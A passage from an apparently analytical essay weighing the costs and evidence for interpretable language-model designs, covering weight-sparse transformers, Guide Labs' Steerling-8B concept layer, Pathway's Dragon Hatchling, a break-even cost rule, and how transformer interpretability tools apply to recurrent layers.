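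The evidence covers very small models and easy tasks. Most of the models had eight layers and a context of 256 tokens, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even the bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. On some tasks, the explanations also failed the strictest kind of test, which checks that swapping two values of a neuron that supposedly mean the same thing makes no difference.

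*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach to single weights. It tested one of OpenAI's sparse models for coding, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense transformer Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

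According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use, which is a savings factor of 0.01 to 0.001. Much of this gap comes from hardware. An NVIDIA H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix-multiplication units, which need dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Special chips would help, but they would need extra wiring to send each nonzero weight to the right place. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

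### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

The company Guide Labs took a much less expensive approach and made only the last step before the output readable. Its Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly one token at a time. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, describes how a concept layer rewrites the transformer's final vector as

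h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Each kᵢ gives the strength of one of 33,732 labelled concepts, and Kᵢ is the vector the model has learned for that concept. The uⱼ and Uⱼ do the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the part that neither set of concepts captures. The output layer is linear, so every token's score is an exact sum of contributions from these parts. If the concept "investing" adds 2 to the score of the word "risk", deleting the concept lowers that score by exactly 2.

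The labels came from an automated system that annotated more than a trillion tokens of training text. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one token.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), published when the model was released in February, reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The June report compares compute instead, and puts Steerling within about 10% of the average score of models that used 2 to 16 times as much. The second column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

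| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling beats the two weakest models only because of GSM8K, and the last stage of its training included extra mathematics data. The compute range also looks too generous. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² operations by the 6ND rule, only slightly more than the 7.6 × 10²² that Guide Labs gives for Steerling.

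It is hard to isolate the concept layer's effect by comparing models from different developers. Guide Labs therefore also trained small models with and without the layer on the same data, and found "a small, fixed scaling offset" instead of a penalty that grows with model size. But a small offset in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. In the ordinary autoregressive models, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.06), where C is compute. The savings factor would be 0.85 if the concept layer raised the loss by 1%, and 0.61 if it raised the loss by 3%. Guide Labs reports the change in the exponents but not this factor.

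The fitted curves don't reliably show how much efficiency the concept layer loses at 8 billion parameters either. In the smallest models, the layer holds 89% of the parameters, so those models are unusually inefficient and the improvement with size looks too steep. At 8 billion parameters the share is only 4%, so the real loss of efficiency may well be small. But the ordinary models in the comparison used at most about 10²⁰ operations and Steerling used 760 times as much, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Comparing Steerling with a matched 8-billion-parameter model without the layer would settle the question.

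### What Steerling makes readable

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 88% of the size of a typical token's score. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the score a person can understand. A language model rated how well the words each labelled concept promotes fit the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

Steering is a more direct test. If a concept's label is accurate, adding the concept's vector should make the model write about that concept. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and for the quality of the writing. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts failed to respond at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15. That is about the same as the 1.16 scored by asking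 for the concept in the prompt before the extra training.

Guide Labs also advertises that the model can trace its output to the training data. The software looks for training passages that resemble the output, but Guide Labs says in the report that this doesn't measure whether those passages caused the output.

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The exact sum resolves part of this objection, because every concept in it affects the output. But the sum doesn't show how the underlying transformer computed the concept strengths. Those strengths can also carry hidden information beyond their labels, which is called concept leakage. During pretraining, Guide Labs limited leakage by often replacing the model's own concept strengths with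 the correct labels. It had phased this out by the end of training, so the final model lacks that protection.

### Dragon Hatchling

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, tried to make the recurrent state itself readable. Their design, from the company Pathway, is a form of linear attention with an unusually large number of neurons for its size, with 32,768 in a model of only 25 million parameters. Each neuron has its own 256 numbers in every layer's state. Neuron activity is never negative, and only about 5% of neurons are active at any token. Each token therefore changes only a small part of the state, so researchers can ask what information each part stores.

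Kosowski and colleagues report that individual connections between neurons strengthen when the text mentions a particular concept, even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's, because a connection can strengthen when a concept appears even if the model doesn't depend on that connection.

They also report that the design rivals GPT-2-style transformers with 10 million to a billion parameters. In the translation test, the version that matched the transformer at every size had gates that the basic design lacks. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the early comparisons between Mamba and Pythia showed how much better a new architecture can look against an old baseline.

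The two designs had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but not necessarily the same compute. Dragon Hatchling's layers all share one set of weights, so a ten-layer model uses each weight ten times per token, while a transformer uses most of its weights once. Such a model would need about ten times as much arithmetic to match the transformer's loss, a savings factor of about 0.1. Software that skips inactive neurons might avoid much of the extra arithmetic.

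The design also gives up the small memory that made recurrent models attractive. At two bytes per number, the state of that ten-layer, 25-million-parameter model takes up 160 MiB, more than three times as much as its weights. The state of the recurrent layers in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 222 MiB.

Pathway's next model is less readable in one respect, because it reasons without putting any intermediate steps into words. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a 150-million-parameter system for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It solved 29.5% of them at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its lowest setting, scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut, but Pathway's model was trained for such puzzles. Its exact update rules are secret, and the outside researchers who confirmed the score had no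 access to its weights. The paper's controlled experiments examine what the model gets right and wrong, not what happens inside it.

### The break-even rule below parity

When s is below 1, the new model costs more to train than the old one even if nothing goes wrong. Some other benefit has to make up the difference. Let V be its value to the laboratory, which it gets only if the model works. The rule becomes

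(1 − p)V > (1/s − 1 + p)C + F.

The table assumes a 20% chance of failure and preparation costs of 5% of the training budget.

| Savings factor | Value needed, in training budgets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 124 |
| 0.001 | 1,249 |

With a training budget of $100 million, a design at 0.9 must bring in $45 million of extra value. That is a lot, but a company could earn it from customers who want to inspect their models. Without the risk of failure, the figure would drop to about $16 million, so a successful trial model would help more than a small gain in efficiency.

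At 0.01, the design has to be worth $12.4 billion. Weight-sparse models also need at least 100 times as much computation to serve. If the laboratory would normally spend twice its training budget on serving, the required value rises to about $32 billion. No plausible improvement in risk or software would lower these figures much. Even without p and F, training would still cost $10 billion for a model that would otherwise cost $100 million.

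Steerling may be close enough to parity for the first calculation to apply, but its training shows why p matters. Midway through a run of about 161,000 GPU-hours, the model's MMLU score started to fall, and it ended at 30%, not far above chance. The main cause was a schedule that masked more and more of the text, which had looked slightly better in tests with a billion parameters. Guide Labs found this and several other faults only after the full run. Training on another 150 billion tokens, an eighth of the original amount, repaired most of the damage and raised MMLU to 46%. The masking schedule was unrelated to interpretability, but a laboratory that changes several things at once takes on the risks of all of them.

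### Who gets the benefit

Recurrent layers save money for the laboratory that uses them, but they still took years to reach a model as large as Kimi K3. Laboratories have less incentive to pursue interpretability because much of its benefit goes to other people. If it exposes a dangerous fault before release, the public avoids the harm, and other laboratories can learn from the discovery.

Suppose an interpretable model is worth 60% of the training budget to society, but the laboratory receives only a third of that value, or 20%, and the rest is what economists call an externality. At a savings factor of 0.9, the laboratory needs a benefit worth 45% of the budget to switch, so it will keep the ordinary transformer even though switching would be worthwhile overall.

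Some of the benefits could still be private, and debugging is the clearest candidate. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, to the concepts that contributed to it, then suppresses them while the model is running. If this worked reliably, it could save a laboratory a round of retraining. The steering scores are a reason for caution, though, because a well-written prompt did about as well.

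Customers may also pay for a model they can inspect. Adebayo (2024), the chief executive of Guide Labs, makes this case in *Interpretable Intelligence*, arguing that reverse engineering has not produced systems people can reliably steer. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might want an inspectable model. But Adebayo is selling one, so purchases by independent customers would be much better evidence.

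Pathway has selling points other than interpretability. *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, lists reasoning, memory, running costs and use by companies among its topics, but not interpretability. An interpretable architecture could spread because of some other advantage, but its developers might then give up interpretability whenever it conflicts with that advantage.

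Regulators could change the calculation more than customers can. A rule that required inspection of a model's internal computations for approval would increase V, possibly by the value of the whole market. It would also apply to every laboratory at once, so none would fall behind by switching first. But the rule would need a test that distinguishes a readable model from one that only looks readable, and the designs so far have no such test in common.

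### Which lessons carry over from the hybrids

Recurrent models spread after developers stopped trying to replace every attention layer. A few attention layers can restore most of a recurrent model's recall, because later layers can use what those layers retrieve. Steerling similarly keeps an ordinary transformer and adds a readable layer at the end. But partial replacement works less well for interpretability, because a few readable layers don't make the rest readable, and the computation people most want to see may take place in the rest.

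Guide Labs ran into this problem with the remainder ε. Removing it forces everything through the concepts, labelled or not. The company tried this, found that the model became noticeably less capable, and kept the remainder.

Conversion looks more promising. Amazon and others converted transformers into hybrids that replaced the originals. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. The dense model stays in use and the sparse one serves only as a tool for studying it, so the sparse model's poor efficiency matters much less.

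They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse partner, they found the channel that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change back to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Two successes in a four-layer model are weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier system, but a laboratory could limit the work to one kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

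Gao and colleagues also suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger models contain similar circuits. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A sparse equivalent would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. The lower figure is roughly what it would take to train a model with Kimi K3's active parameter count on 50 trillion tokens. A large laboratory could do that as research, but hardly as a routine step.

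The designs differ in how well they fit existing hardware and software. Steerling's concept layer uses ordinary matrix operations and also works in models that generate one token at a time, so a laboratory could adopt it without adopting diffusion. Dragon Hatchling can use software for linear attention, but its large state would make it harder to serve. Weight-sparse models are entirely unsuited to the fastest part of a GPU, a far worse case of the problem that held back Mamba's first version.

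None of the three designs has had a matched test at a convincing scale, which is what persuaded Moonshot to build Kimi K3. Such a test would have to measure readability as well as loss. The hybrids' history suggests it should also measure recall, at least for Dragon Hatchling, since the proofs about fixed-size memories apply to it too.

### Reading recurrent layers with tools made for transformers

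Architectures built to be interpretable also compete with tools that interpret ordinary models after training. As these tools improve, a readable design offers less of an advantage, much as sliding windows reduced the value of Griffin. The spread of hybrids makes the tools harder to apply, because researchers developed most of the tools on transformers.

Many interpretability tools built for transformers should still work on these architectures. They all pass a vector for each token from layer to layer, and a tool that reads those vectors can work regardless of what kind of layer produced them. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested three such methods on Mamba and RWKV. One steers a model by adding a vector, another reads its provisional prediction partway through the network, and the third tries to recover correct answers from inside a model trained to give false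 ones. Most of them worked, and some worked better when the researchers also used the recurrent state.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026), Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into a large set of features that are each active on few tokens. They used an existing autoencoder for Pythia but trained their own for Mamba because they found no good public one for its middle layers. They ran both autoencoders on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and looked for the Pythia feature that best matched each Mamba feature.

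Nagaraj and colleagues' main result is that 99.98% of the Mamba features "align" with a Pythia feature, but this figure means much less than it seems to. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted any overlap above 0.35 as alignment, and the highest overlap was only 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means they share just 58.

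The study set its threshold after the scores were known, and it acknowledges that it has no baseline from random pairs. That baseline matters because features that are active on many tokens overlap by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would have an overlap of about 0.38, in the middle of the range that counts as aligned. A separate comparison cited in the study also found broadly similar features using a different measure. The study shows that sparse autoencoders can run on Mamba, but it doesn't establish that the two architectures learn the same concepts.

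Tools that display attention weights face a more basic difficulty, because most layers of a hybrid such as Kimi K3 have no such weights. Researchers can calculate an equivalent, however, because the state update is linear. Writing out the general update Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + vₜkₜᵀ for all earlier tokens gives

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀMᵢ₊₁Mᵢ₊₂⋯Mₜqₜ).

The bracket is a single number, the weight of token i in the output at token t after all the decay and correction in between. Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative and need not add up to one. Computing them for every pair of tokens takes work that grows quadratically with the length of the text, which recurrent layers were meant to avoid, but this is manageable for a short passage.
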